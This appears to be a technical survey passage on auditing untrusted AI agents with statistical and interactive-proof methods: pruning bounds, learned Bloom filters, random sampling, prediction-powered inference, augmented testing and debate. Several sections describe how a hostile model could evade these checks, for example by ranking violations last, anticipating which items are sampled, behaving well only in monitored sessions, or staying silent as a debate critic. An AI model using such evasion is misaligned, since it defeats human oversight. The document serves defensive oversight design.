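The model suggests A and C. The overseer adds up the figures and confirms that this takes 9 hours and scores 65. It then considers the eight sets without A. If it were possible to do part of an audit, the best use of 10 hours would be all of B and three hours of C, which scores 42 + 15 = 57. No set in this branch can score more than that, so the overseer drops all eight without checking them individually. It also drops the four sets containing both A and B, because they need at least 11 hours. Among the remaining four, A and C is the best set that fits within 10 hours.

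If the model had instead suggested C and D, which score 37, the limit of 57 wouldn't have ruled out the sets without A. The overseer would have had to search them, but would still have chosen A and C. If the model falsely claimed that every set containing A is worthless, the overseer would still keep those sets in the search, because their optimistic estimate is 40 + 36 = 76. The model can therefore change how many sets the overseer examines, but not which set it chooses. This assumes that the hours and scores are right. A model that supplied the scores could control the choice.

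Statisticians use the same principle in *safe screening*. Suppose a researcher wants to predict a disease from 20,000 gene measurements, using a method that gives most of them a weight of exactly zero. Removing the zero-weight measurements in advance makes the problem much smaller without changing the solution. *Gap Safe screening rules for sparsity enforcing penalties* (2016) calls a rule safe if it removes only measurements whose weight must be zero in the optimal solution.

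The proof that a weight is zero comes from a companion problem called the dual. In the lasso, a common method of this kind, measurement j gets zero weight if |xⱼ·θ*| < 1, where xⱼ is the column of its values and θ* is the dual solution. The researcher doesn't know θ* in advance, but can take any valid guess θ and calculate a radius r around it within which θ* must lie. If |xⱼ·θ| + r‖xⱼ‖ < 1, every point within that radius passes the test, so the researcher can drop the measurement. Suppose |xⱼ·θ| = 0.7 and ‖xⱼ‖ = 1. If r = 0.2, the sum is 0.9 and the researcher drops the measurement, but if r = 0.4, the sum is 1.1 and the measurement stays.

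*Expanding boundaries of Gap Safe screening* (2021) gives the radius as r = √(2 · Gap/α), where α is a constant that depends on the problem and Gap is the difference between the original problem's value and its dual's value at the current guesses. Bad guesses have a large gap, so they give a large radius. *Celer* (2018) notes that the rule is safe for any valid pair of guesses, and that a crude pair only reduces the number of removals. An untrusted model could therefore supply the guesses, although these papers don't discuss hostile ones. The savings vary a lot. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) reports training speedups of 1.07 to 18.96 times on one small breast-cancer dataset.

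An overseer of AI agents can sometimes get a similar guarantee. If a sandbox has no network connection, the actions inside it can't have sent data out, so the overseer can skip them all when searching for leaks. The sandbox then becomes part of the trusted base. But it is hard to think of a comparable bound for whether an action was deceptive.

### A backup for everything the model misses

The learned Bloom filter from the first section instead uses a second filter to store every member that the model fails to recognise. An ordinary Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Adding a member sets a few bits to 1, at positions given by hash functions, which turn an item into seemingly random numbers. To look up an item, the filter checks the bits at its positions. If any bit is 0, the item can't be a member. If all are 1, the filter returns "yes", which is occasionally a false alarm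 because other members may have set those bits.

Kraska and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, tested the learned version on 1.7 million addresses of phishing websites. An ordinary filter with a 1% false-alarm rate needs 2.04 MB. They trained a neural network of only 0.026 MB to recognise phishing addresses. With its threshold set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate addresses, the network missed 55% of the phishing ones. They put the missed addresses into a backup filter, which checks every address the network rejects. Together, the network and backup filter take up 1.31 MB, 36% less than the ordinary filter, and miss no phishing address on the list. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the network missed 76% of the phishing addresses and the saving fell to 15%.

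A useless model would waste space. If the network had recognised none of the addresses, the backup would have had to store all 1.7 million, bringing the total to about 2.4 MB. A model can also cause false alarms. If the model's false-alarm rate is F and the backup's is G, the combined rate is F + (1 − F)G, so a model that answers "yes" to everything blocks every legitimate site.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which items people look up. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) describes a set of 1,000 numbers below one million, half of which lie between 1,000 and 2,000. The model answers "yes" to everything in that range, so it is wrong about roughly 500 numbers. The false-alarm rate is 0.05% if queries are spread over the whole million, 0.5% if they are spread over numbers below 100,000, and 100% if they are all for non-members between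 1,000 and 2,000. (The first two figures come from counting the non-members and are higher than the paper's.) Mitzenmacher proves that the rate on a test set is a good estimate of the future rate if the test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the queries.

Mitzenmacher's "sandwich" design adds another ordinary filter in front of the model. Nothing this first filter rejects reaches the model, so the overall false-alarm rate can't exceed the first filter's rate, however bad the model is. This holds as long as nobody uses knowledge of the hash functions to choose queries.

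Designers also have to make sure that the structure rules out the dangerous kind of error. When a filter stores phishing sites, missing one is dangerous, while flagging a safe site is only a nuisance. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) gives the opposite example of a filter that stores trusted email senders, where mistaking a spammer for a trusted sender lets spam through. If an overseer stored a list of permitted commands in a learned Bloom filter, the backup would guarantee that permitted commands always pass, but the model could also let forbidden ones pass.

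### What attacks on learned data structures have degraded

Attackers of learned Bloom filters mostly try to produce false alarms, which cause pointless disk reads in databases. Almashaqbeh and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 8 times for lookups in Meta's RocksDB, which uses conventional filters. With learned filters, attackers can also exploit the model, for example by altering an item's features until the model accepts it. Almashaqbeh and colleagues design learned filters with secret keys and prove a limit on an attacker's chance of finding a new false alarm, even if the attacker has chosen all the earlier queries. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

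In *How to Train Your Filter*, Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026) compared learned filters with two alternatives that don't use a trained model. When queries resembled the training data, learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false alarms. When a few queries came up repeatedly, their false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to over 40%, because a learned filter repeats its mistake each time the query returns. Adaptive filters, which correct themselves after each false alarm, had up to 1,000 times fewer false alarms than the others under adversarial queries. Running the model also made lookups up to 10,000 times slower. Neither the false alarms nor the slowdown caused a learned filter to miss a member.

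Learned indexes, which predict where an entry sits in a sorted list, are similar. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of attacks that insert entries to make these predictions worse. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies attacks on an index that approximates positions with straight-line segments and then runs a binary search near the predicted position. Adding 10% more entries, placed to do harm, made the index up to 120 times larger and lookups up to 22% slower. Lookups still find the right position because of the binary search.

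Even after the 120-fold increase, the index was much smaller than a B+-tree, the conventional alternative. It grew from about 0.01 MB to 1.2 MB, while the B+-tree needed 15.6 MB for the same data. On the other real datasets, the index grew by a factor of between 1.46 and 6.73. But the growth would still be a problem for someone who had planned for the smaller size, and the B+-tree grew by only about 10%.

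### Random checks of the skipped items

When the overseer has neither a bound nor a backup, the remaining option is to test a random sample of what the model cleared.

Suppose the model clears 9,000 of the 10,000 actions, and the overseer tests 300 of those at random and finds no violations. If a share q of the cleared actions were violations, the chance of 300 clean tests would be about (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the cleared actions, or 90, are violations. If the overseer finds one violation in the 300 tests, the limit rises to about 140.

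This calculation doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or motives, but the overseer must draw the sample after the model has fixed its list. A hostile model that knew the sample in advance could put its violations outside it. The 1% limit also assumes that the test catches every violation it examines. If the test catches only a share d of them, the limit rises to 1%/d. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an auditor with that catch rate could rule out only a violation rate above about 7%, or 660 actions. The next section covers estimates that combine the model's labels with human ones.

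A limit of 90 may be good enough for minor violations, such as badly named files, but it is little use if a single violation could be disastrous. The table shows how well sampling detects different numbers of violations among the 9,000.

| Violations among the cleared actions | Chance that 300 random tests find at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 8,550 |
| 5 | 16% | about 4,060 |
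| 20 | 49% | about 1,250 |
| 90 | 95% | about 290 |

If a hostile model needs to get only one action through, the sample has a 96.7% chance of missing it. Catching that action with 95% probability requires testing 95% of the cleared actions, which gives up nearly all the savings from pruning. Sampling is good at showing that a model isn't clearing many violations, but rare, severe violations need a different safeguard.

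The overseer could sample more heavily where a violation would do the most harm. Suppose the system's logs show that 200 of the 9,000 cleared actions used an administrator's password. The overseer could test all 200 and use the other 100 tests on the remaining 8,800. A reliable test would then find every violation among the 200, but the limit on violations among the rest would rise from 1% to about 3%, or 260 actions. The overseer has to pick the high-risk group using facts the model can't alter, since a hostile model would give its worst action a low risk score.

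### Stopping rules for document review

Lawyers searching company emails for evidence and researchers collecting studies for a medical review have used ranked lists for years. A model ranks the documents, and people read from the top until they decide to stop. *Recall* is the share of relevant documents they have found by then. They can't calculate it directly, because they don't know how many relevant documents are left. When a statistical guarantee is necessary, as in some legal cases, *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recommends stopping rules based on random samples.

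*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) describes such a rule. At some point, the reviewers stop following the ranking and read randomly chosen documents from the rest. They calculate the smallest number of relevant documents in the rest that would put recall below a target such as 95%. They can stop reading once the sample contains so few relevant documents that this result would be improbable if the rest had contained that number or more.

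In one of their datasets, 47 of 5,999 documents were relevant. After the reviewers had found 45, recall was above 95%, but they couldn't know this without ruling out that 3 or more of the 5,029 unread documents were relevant. That would take about 3,200 random draws if none turned up a relevant document. In another dataset, with 240 relevant documents, they only had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which takes about 700 draws. So here too, rare targets require more checking.

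Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran each rule 100 times on each of 21 datasets from past reviews, with a target of 95% recall.

| Stopping rule | Average work saved | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 39% |
| Random sample of unread documents | 15% | 3.29% |
| Latest ranked documents treated as a random sample | 17% | 0.95% |

The last rule, which looks best, assumes that the documents the model ranks highest are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. That was reasonable for the ordinary classifiers in the study, but a hostile model could put all the relevant documents last, and the long run of irrelevant ones would then look like proof that none were left. Only the random sample protects against an untrusted model. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen say that under the random-sample rule, a bad model only reduces the work saved. They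 also note that they didn't formally correct for repeated testing as reading continues, although the error rate stayed below 5% in practice.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) measured several other rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. The *knee* rule stops when new relevant documents become much rarer. One version saved 75% of the reading and reached 91% recall on average. The *target* rule first finds a few relevant documents at random, then follows the ranking until it has found all of them again. With five such documents, it saved 33% of the reading and reached 99.9% recall.

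The target rule also gives some protection against a hostile ranking if the model doesn't know which documents are in the target set. The reviewers would stop before reaching 70% recall only if all five target documents were among the first 70% of relevant documents in the ranking, which has a probability of about 0.7⁵, or 17%. With ten target documents, the probability is about 3%. But if 20 of 10,000 actions were violations, the overseer would need about 2,400 random tests to find five of them before starting on the ranking.

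Fletcher and Stevenson's own approach ignores recall and stops when the answer to the medical question seems settled. One of their stopping rules, used to decide whether a test's false-positive rate was above or below 10%, saved 85% of the reading and found only 31% of the relevant studies, yet it gave the same answer as the full evidence 97% of the time. This works because the answer is an average, which a few more studies rarely change much. An overseer could use a similar stopping rule to estimate how often an agent breaks minor rules, but it would work poorly for finding a single act of sabotage, because one unread document can reverse the answer.

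Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 published reviews and found that authors didn't always report important details such as their stopping rules. About 12% of the reviews used software with machine-learning features, and in roughly 90% of those the authors didn't make clear whether they had used the features.

### When a budget turns a ranking into pruning

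Some reviewers stop when they run out of time. The model only reorders the documents, which would be harmless if reviewers read all of them, but when they stop early, the ranking determines which documents nobody reads.

A deadline can also leave actions untested. Suppose the 10,000 actions are changes to a product that ships on Friday, and the overseer can test 500 a day from Monday to Friday. If the product ships with all the changes, 7,500 of them will be untested, just as if the model had cleared them. The overseer can prevent this by shipping only the tested changes, but then most of the work has to wait.

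Even a budget of 9,900 tests would find nothing under the hostile ranking from the first section, which puts all twenty violations last.

Pruning can also happen without a deadline. If 10,000 new actions arrive every day and the overseer tests the 500 most suspicious, the backlog grows by 9,500 a day. An action near the bottom of the ranking may never be tested, even though nobody has decided to skip it. If the agent's work goes ahead in the meantime, the action has in effect been approved because the model ranked it low.

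The overseer could reserve part of the budget for random tests, for example by spending 400 of the 500 daily tests on the highest-ranked actions and 100 on a random sample of the other 9,600. After 30 days without a violation in the random tests, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate among these low-ranked actions falls to about 0.1%. But 0.1% of the 288,000 low-ranked actions from those 30 days is still almost 290 violations, about the same as the limit for a single day after 100 tests. The limit on the number of violations stays the same because the overseer still tests only about 1% of the low-ranked actions, so each one has about a 99% chance of not being tested.

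## Statistical guarantees for human audits that use model labels

In the random checks described above, the overseer used the model's verdicts only to decide which items to sample. An overseer can also use the verdicts to help estimate how common violations are, without trusting any single verdict.

Suppose an overseer has 100,000 transcripts of an agent's work and can pay people to label 1,000 of them. Unknown to the overseer, 2,000 transcripts (2%) contain violations. If people label 1,000 random transcripts, the share with violations has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. The estimate will usually fall within two standard errors of the true rate, between about 1.1% and 2.9%.

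### Correcting the model's count

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to narrow this range. The model labels every transcript, people label a random sample, and the overseer uses the sample to measure and remove the model's bias. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ].

The first sum covers the N = 100,000 transcripts with a model label f, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The second covers the n = 1,000 transcripts that also have a human label Y. (The formula treats these as a separate draw from the same source, but taking them from the 100,000 changes the figures below only slightly.)

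Suppose the model wrongly flags 300 clean transcripts and misses 200 violations. It flags 2,100 transcripts in total, a rate of 2.1%. An average sample of 1,000 contains 3 of the false alarms and 2 of the misses, so the model's rate in the sample is 0.1 percentage points too high. The overseer subtracts this from 2.1% and gets 2.0%. In an unlucky sample with 1 false alarm and 5 misses, the model's rate would be 0.4 points too low, and the overseer would get 2.5%.

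For any fixed model, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the samples the overseer could draw. Because the sample is random, the model's average label in the sample has the same expected value as its average label over all the transcripts. These two terms cancel, leaving the expected human label, which is the true rate. This holds however inaccurate the model is. If the model labels every transcript clean, including those with violations, both of its averages are zero and the overseer gets the human estimate.

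The model's accuracy affects the variance of the estimate, which is σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N. The first term depends on how much the disagreement between model and human varies across transcripts. For the model above, the disagreement variance is about 0.005 and the standard error is 0.23 points. People would have to label about 3,770 transcripts to match that without the model. If the model labels each transcript by coin flip, the disagreement variance rises to about 0.27 and the standard error to 1.65 points, nearly four times the error from human labels alone. A hostile model can't raise the error much further, since the worst possible set of yes-or-no labels gives 1.71 points.

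The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that it contains the true rate 95% of the time in the limit of large samples, but it can do so less often when the model and the overseer rarely disagree. Suppose the model misses 200 violations and raises no false alarms, so its labels give a rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 2%. A random sample of 1,000 has a 13.5% chance of containing none of the misses. The overseer would then see perfect agreement and report an interval of about 1.7% to 1.9%, which excludes the true rate. The same paper also gives intervals that hold at any sample size, which are safer if the model might be hostile.

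### Weighting the model's labels

With coin-flip labels, the overseer would have done better to ignore the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ that makes this possible:

θ̂ = average human label + λ × (model's average over all transcripts − model's average in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier formula, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. The variance is lowest when λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)], where it equals the variance from human labels alone times 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N), with ρ the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of human labels needed by about 80%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about 25%.

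The table shows the standard errors for different models in the example, in percentage points.

| Model's labels | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 false alarms, 200 misses | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Catches 90% of violations, flags 5% of clean transcripts | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Coin flips | 1.65 | 0.44 |
| Every label reversed | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The model in the second row is right about 95% of the time, but using it at full weight is worse than ignoring it. Violations are rare, so its 4,900 false alarms far outnumber the 1,800 violations it catches. A model that is always wrong, as in the last row, is as useful as one that is always right, because the best λ is then negative.

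In practice, the overseer has to estimate λ from the same human labels, which can introduce a small bias and some extra noise. For coin-flip labels and a sample of 1,000, the estimated weight would typically be within about 0.01 of zero, so nearly all the loss disappears. The noise matters more with fewer labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that in large samples their method is never worse than using human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate its exact error in finite samples and find that it beats human labels alone only if the correlation is above a threshold that depends on the number of human labels.

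### When a model judge saves human labels

The table suggests that a judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how many human labels it will save. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight language models that judged one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The benchmark's answer key stood in for the human auditors.

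The method uses the human labels to estimate the share s of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share a of wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the estimated accuracy of the judged model is (q − a)/(s − a). Even under idealised assumptions, the method needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models. It did not need fewer for any pair on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

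Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a random audit. GPT-5.5 answers about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well as Sonnet. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which needed about 31% fewer human labels than a random audit. These results are partly due to the formula, which divides by s − a and so magnifies every error when the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones. PPI++ would give such a judge a small weight instead.

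Choi and colleagues also grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, audited a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because they only determine the groups. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points when each group's sample was proportional to its size, whereas a simple random sample would give about 2.8 points. When every group got the same number of labels, the error rose to 4.56 points because too few labels went to the largest group.

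### Tests that can reject the prediction

Some questions about an agent concern a pattern of behaviour rather than a single rate. For example, an overseer may want to know whether the files an agent opens depend on whether someone is monitoring the session. With a million possible files, comparing monitored and unmonitored sessions could take very many observations. A model's prediction of which files the agent opens can reduce that number, but the overseer doesn't know whether the prediction is accurate.

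Aliakbarpour, Indyk and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Augmented Testing of Discrete Distributions*, give a framework for this. (They apply it to data such as network traffic, so using it on AI agents is an inference.) They measure distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of outcomes. The tester receives real samples, a predicted distribution and a claimed error α, and can answer "accept", "reject" or "inaccurate information". It must satisfy three conditions for a chosen failure probability δ:

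- If the property holds, it rejects with probability at most δ/2.
- If the true distribution is at least ε away from having the property, it accepts with probability at most δ/2.
- If the prediction is within α of the truth, it answers "inaccurate information" with probability at most δ/2.

The first two conditions hold for every prediction, including one an adversary wrote. A bad prediction can make the tester decline to answer, so the overseer must draw more samples, but it can't raise the chance of a wrong answer above the limit.

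The number of samples a prediction saves can depend on what it predicts. Suppose the overseer wants to check whether an agent's behaviour still matches a known baseline with a million possible outcomes, and ε is 0.1. Without a prediction, this takes on the order of 100,000 samples. Now suppose the model predicts a distribution that is 0.5 away from the baseline, with a claimed error of 0.1. If the claim is right, the true distribution is at least 0.4 away from the baseline. The overseer can pick the set of outcomes where the prediction and the baseline differ most and count how often the agent's behaviour falls in it. Leaving out constant factors, the theorem gives 1/(0.5 − 0.1)², or about 6 samples. But if the model predicts that the behaviour is within 0.1 of the baseline, the test still takes on the order of 100,000 samples, the same as without a prediction.

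The question about monitored sessions is a test of independence. Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens (2026), in *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions*, prove how many samples such a test needs. For a failure probability of 0.1, the number is on the order of the larger of

√N/ε² and (n₁Nα)^(1/3) / ε^(4/3),

where N is the number of possible combinations of outcomes and n₁ is the number of outcomes of the variable that has the most. They prove that no tester can do better by more than a constant factor.

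In the example, n₁ is one million files and N is two million, since each session is either monitored or not. With ε = 0.25 and constant factors left out, a useless prediction (α = 1) gives 80,000 samples. A prediction within 0.125 of the truth halves this to 40,000. Below an error of about 0.02, the first expression is larger, so better predictions don't reduce the number below about 22,600.

The tester detects a bad prediction by counting coincidences. It divides each file into equal buckets, with more buckets for files that should be common according to the prediction, and assigns each real opening to one of its file's buckets at random. Suppose there are 1,000 files and one of them accounts for 20% of openings. A correct prediction gives this file about 200 buckets, each with about 0.1% of openings, so two openings rarely land in the same one. If the prediction misses the file, it may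 have only one bucket, and two random openings will both land there 4% of the time. When coincidences are more frequent than α allows, the tester answers "inaccurate information". (It also adds buckets for files that appear often in an early batch of real samples, which limits the harm from a bad prediction.)

If the prediction passes, the tester compares real pairs of file and monitoring status with artificial pairs, which combine the file from one observation with the status from another. The two kinds of pair have the same distribution only if the files don't depend on monitoring.

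An overseer usually doesn't know α. Aliakbarpour, Indyk and colleagues start with a very small value, which needs the fewest samples, and run the test. If it returns "inaccurate information", they raise α to a level that doubles the sample size and run it again, until the test accepts or rejects. For the problems in their paper, this search multiplies the expected number of samples by at most a factor on the order of log log(n/ε), where n is the number of possible outcomes.

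The α at which the search stops is not an estimate of the prediction's error, which may be much larger. A prediction can be badly wrong in ways that don't affect the test. An overseer should therefore not take a successful test as evidence that the model's predictions are accurate enough to use elsewhere.

In experiments, predictions reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of more than 20 on data built to be hard for the standard test, and by up to 40% on real network traffic. *Better Private Distribution Testing by Leveraging Unverified Auxiliary Data* (Aliakbarpour, Burudgunte and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to sensitive data, where the analyst must also protect people's privacy.

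### Letting the model choose what people label

With uniform random sampling, people label many transcripts whose label is already almost certain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model judges to help choose which items people label. Several judges score each item as it arrives. The algorithm uses the scores and all earlier human labels to set an audit probability π, and a person then labels the item with probability π.

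In the method's simplest form, each item contributes m + (R/π)(Y − m) to the average, where Y is the human label, m is the algorithm's prediction of it, π is the probability that a person labels the item, and R is 1 if a person does and 0 otherwise. If π is 10%, the correction from a labelled item counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar items that nobody checked. Since R/π is 1 on average, the expected contribution is Y whatever the prediction was. The full method also learns how much weight to give the prediction.

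Gao and colleagues prove that the best audit probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, given the judges' scores. The label's standard deviation is 0.5 for an item with a 50% chance of being a violation and about 0.1 for an item with a 1% chance, so people should label the first kind about five times as often. The algorithm also keeps the audit probability above a fixed minimum so every item has some chance of an audit.

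In simulations, auditing the items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse than choosing items uniformly at random. Disagreement is a poor guide because judges can all agree on an item that people would find hard to judge. Auditing the items on which the judges were undecided on average did about as well as random choice, and the learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than random choice to reach a 95% interval 6 points wide.

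Overseers may also want to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because checking it repeatedly gives it many chances to miss the true rate. For each candidate rate, Gao and colleagues' algorithm simulates a series of bets that would be fair if that rate were true. It drops the candidate if the bets ever multiply the starting stake by 20. Fair bets have at most a 5% chance of ever doing this, so the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout the audit, and the overseer can stop at any time.

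The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on three datasets that people had already labelled. The judges for the real data were GPT-6-Luna, Claude-Haiku-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table gives the average number of human labels needed for an interval 10 points wide.

| Quantity estimated | New method | Best rival | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label in simulated data | 620 | 734 | 16% |
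| How often a DeepSeek model agrees with people about which chatbot answer is better | 870 | 1,100 | 21% |
| Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Share of headlines containing misinformation | 616 | 742 | 17% |

The competing methods also use model predictions and allow stopping at any time. Allowing this requires more human labels. In the chatbot data, where the true agreement rate is about 62%, the new method needs 870 human labels to get a 95% interval 10 points wide. An overseer who fixed the sample size in advance could get an ordinary interval of the same width from about 360 random human labels, without a model. An overseer who can commit to a sample size should do so and use the model's labels to narrow the interval further. In the simulated data, a fixed audit of about 2,000 labels gave an interval 3.4 points wide with the new method, 3.7 with standard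 prediction-powered inference, and about 4.4 with human labels alone.

Gao and colleagues also made the simulated judges worse in three ways. They biased all the judges in the same direction, so that a judge that would have given a probability of 50% gave 82%. They raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. They also made all the judges fail together on about 8% of items by reversing how their scores responded to a hidden factor that influenced the human labels. In each case, the intervals kept their 95% guarantee and the method still needed the fewest human labels. This fits the theory, in which the guarantee comes from the random draws and the judges affect only the number of labels. However, the simulated judges failed in fixed patterns and did not react to the audit.

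### What the guarantees assume

The model must not be able to predict which transcripts people will label. Suppose it can identify the 1,000 in advance, labels those correctly and marks everything else as clean. The human labels then match the model's labels exactly, so the overseer makes no correction and reports a rate of about 0.02% instead of 2%. As with the random checks of skipped items, the overseer must draw the sample only after the model's labels are final. If the agent can identify which sessions people will review, it can behave well in those, and even an audit without model labels will give the wrong answer.

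The model must also be fixed before the audit, because the guarantee depends on predictions made independently of the audit data (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). If the overseer trains the model on the 1,000 human labels, it may learn to reproduce them, and the correction then shrinks towards zero while the errors on the other transcripts remain. Rewriting a prompt until the model agrees with the audited labels can have the same effect. The overseer can instead train on some of the human labels and use the rest for the audit. Zrnic and Candès's method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) trains on the labelled data and still corrects the bias, and they find it more precise than splitting the labels. Gao and colleagues' algorithm can keep learning during the audit because it makes each prediction before it sees that item's human label.

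Adaptive auditing also needs the assumption that the items come from a source that doesn't change. If an agent behaves well until the overseer stops auditing and then starts breaking rules, the interval doesn't apply to the later work. A random sample from a finished set of transcripts doesn't need this assumption, because the overseer is estimating only the rate in that set.

The human labels must be correct because the method replaces the model's bias with any bias in those labels. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. If people wrongly flag a share a of clean transcripts and catch a share s of violations, the estimate is off by a(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ on average, where θ is the true rate. With a = 1%, s = 90% and θ = 2%, the estimate will centre on 2.78%. With the same θ, no false alarms and the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it will centre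 on 0.27%. Extra labels narrow the interval but don't correct this error. An overseer who knows a and s can solve for θ, but estimating them requires a set of transcripts whose true labels are known, for example from expert review. The error can also be harder to spot if people see the model's label first and tend to agree with it.

Finally, these methods estimate an average. With the good model from the first example, the overseer can say that roughly 1,550 to 2,450 of the 100,000 transcripts contain violations. This is enough to tell whether a new version of the agent breaks rules much more often than the old one. It doesn't identify the violations, and the 200 that the model missed are still marked as clean, apart from the few in the human sample. The estimate also doesn't help find a single act of sabotage, which would change the rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

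## Interactive proofs that need few human judgements

A random audit can estimate how often an agent breaks the rules, but an overseer working alone needs 10,000 tests to show that none of 10,000 actions broke a rule. The overseer can sometimes use fewer tests by making an untrusted model argue for its answer and then checking the argument.

An *interactive proof* is a protocol in which a strong, untrusted *prover* tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. Suppose the overseer has two maps of a computer network, each showing 1,000 numbered machines and the links between them. The model claims that the maps show two different networks, rather than one network with its machines numbered differently. There are too many possible renumberings to check them all, so the overseer secretly picks one of the maps at random, renumbers its machines at random, and asks the model which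 map it came from. A strong enough model can always tell if the networks differ. If they are the same, the renumbered map contains no clue about the overseer's choice, so the model can only guess. If the overseer repeats this test 20 times, a model making a false claim has about a one in a million chance (1/2²⁰) of answering correctly every time, however much computing power it has.

In general, interactive proofs are complete, and their soundness holds against every possible prover. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that under the field's best-known theorem, IP = PSPACE, a verifier with limited time can check any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation itself takes exponentially long.

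The honest prover in that theorem may need exponential time, which no real model has. A *doubly efficient* proof limits the honest prover to polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the input's length. The verifier does far less work than the prover, and soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

These proofs work only if someone can write the computation as code. Nobody can write code for "would the user have approved this action?", so the overseer has to ask a person. Theorists model the person as a black box, or *oracle*, which returns answers without revealing how it reached them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and similar theorems are false for computations that consult a black box. The usual protocols turn each step of a computation into an equation, which they can't do for steps hidden inside a black box.

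### Adding a second model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem with *debate*, in which a second model criticises the first. Suppose the first model, the proposer, claims that all 10,000 actions complied with the rules. The second, the critic, names one action that it says broke a rule, and a person judges only that action. If the person finds a violation, the overseer rejects the claim. An honest critic will name a violation if it knows of one, and a dishonest critic can't get a true claim rejected because the person will see that the named action complied. The overseer therefore needs one human judgement instead of 10,000.

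The general protocol works the same way. The proposer writes out every step of a long computation, the critic names a step it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. In another version, the proposer states only what the computation looks like at its midpoint, the critic chooses the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half. Twenty halvings reduce a million steps to one. In both versions, the verifier asks people a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

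However, one of the two models has to be honest. If the critic misses the violation or deliberately stays silent, the overseer accepts a false claim, so the protocol isn't sound against every prover. The honest model must also accurately predict how people would answer any question that comes up. Training is supposed to produce an honest critic by rewarding each model when the other loses. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposal, the debate runs without a human judge after training, and the overseer trusts the proposer's answer unless the critic objects.

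People also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the final result can be to changes in the probabilities of human answers. If changing each of these probabilities by at most d changes the probability of the final result by less than K × d, the verifier needs on the order of K² judgements. The claim that all 10,000 actions complied is extremely sensitive. It is certain to pass if people are certain to approve each action, but passes only 37% of the time if they approve each one with a probability of 99.99%. K is then at least 6,300 and K² about 40 million, so asking about all 10,000 actions would take far fewer judgements.

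Even with K = 1, the protocol as printed has the verifier draw about 20 million answers to the disputed question. This number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it would need to be much smaller for the protocol to be practical. A version that the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.

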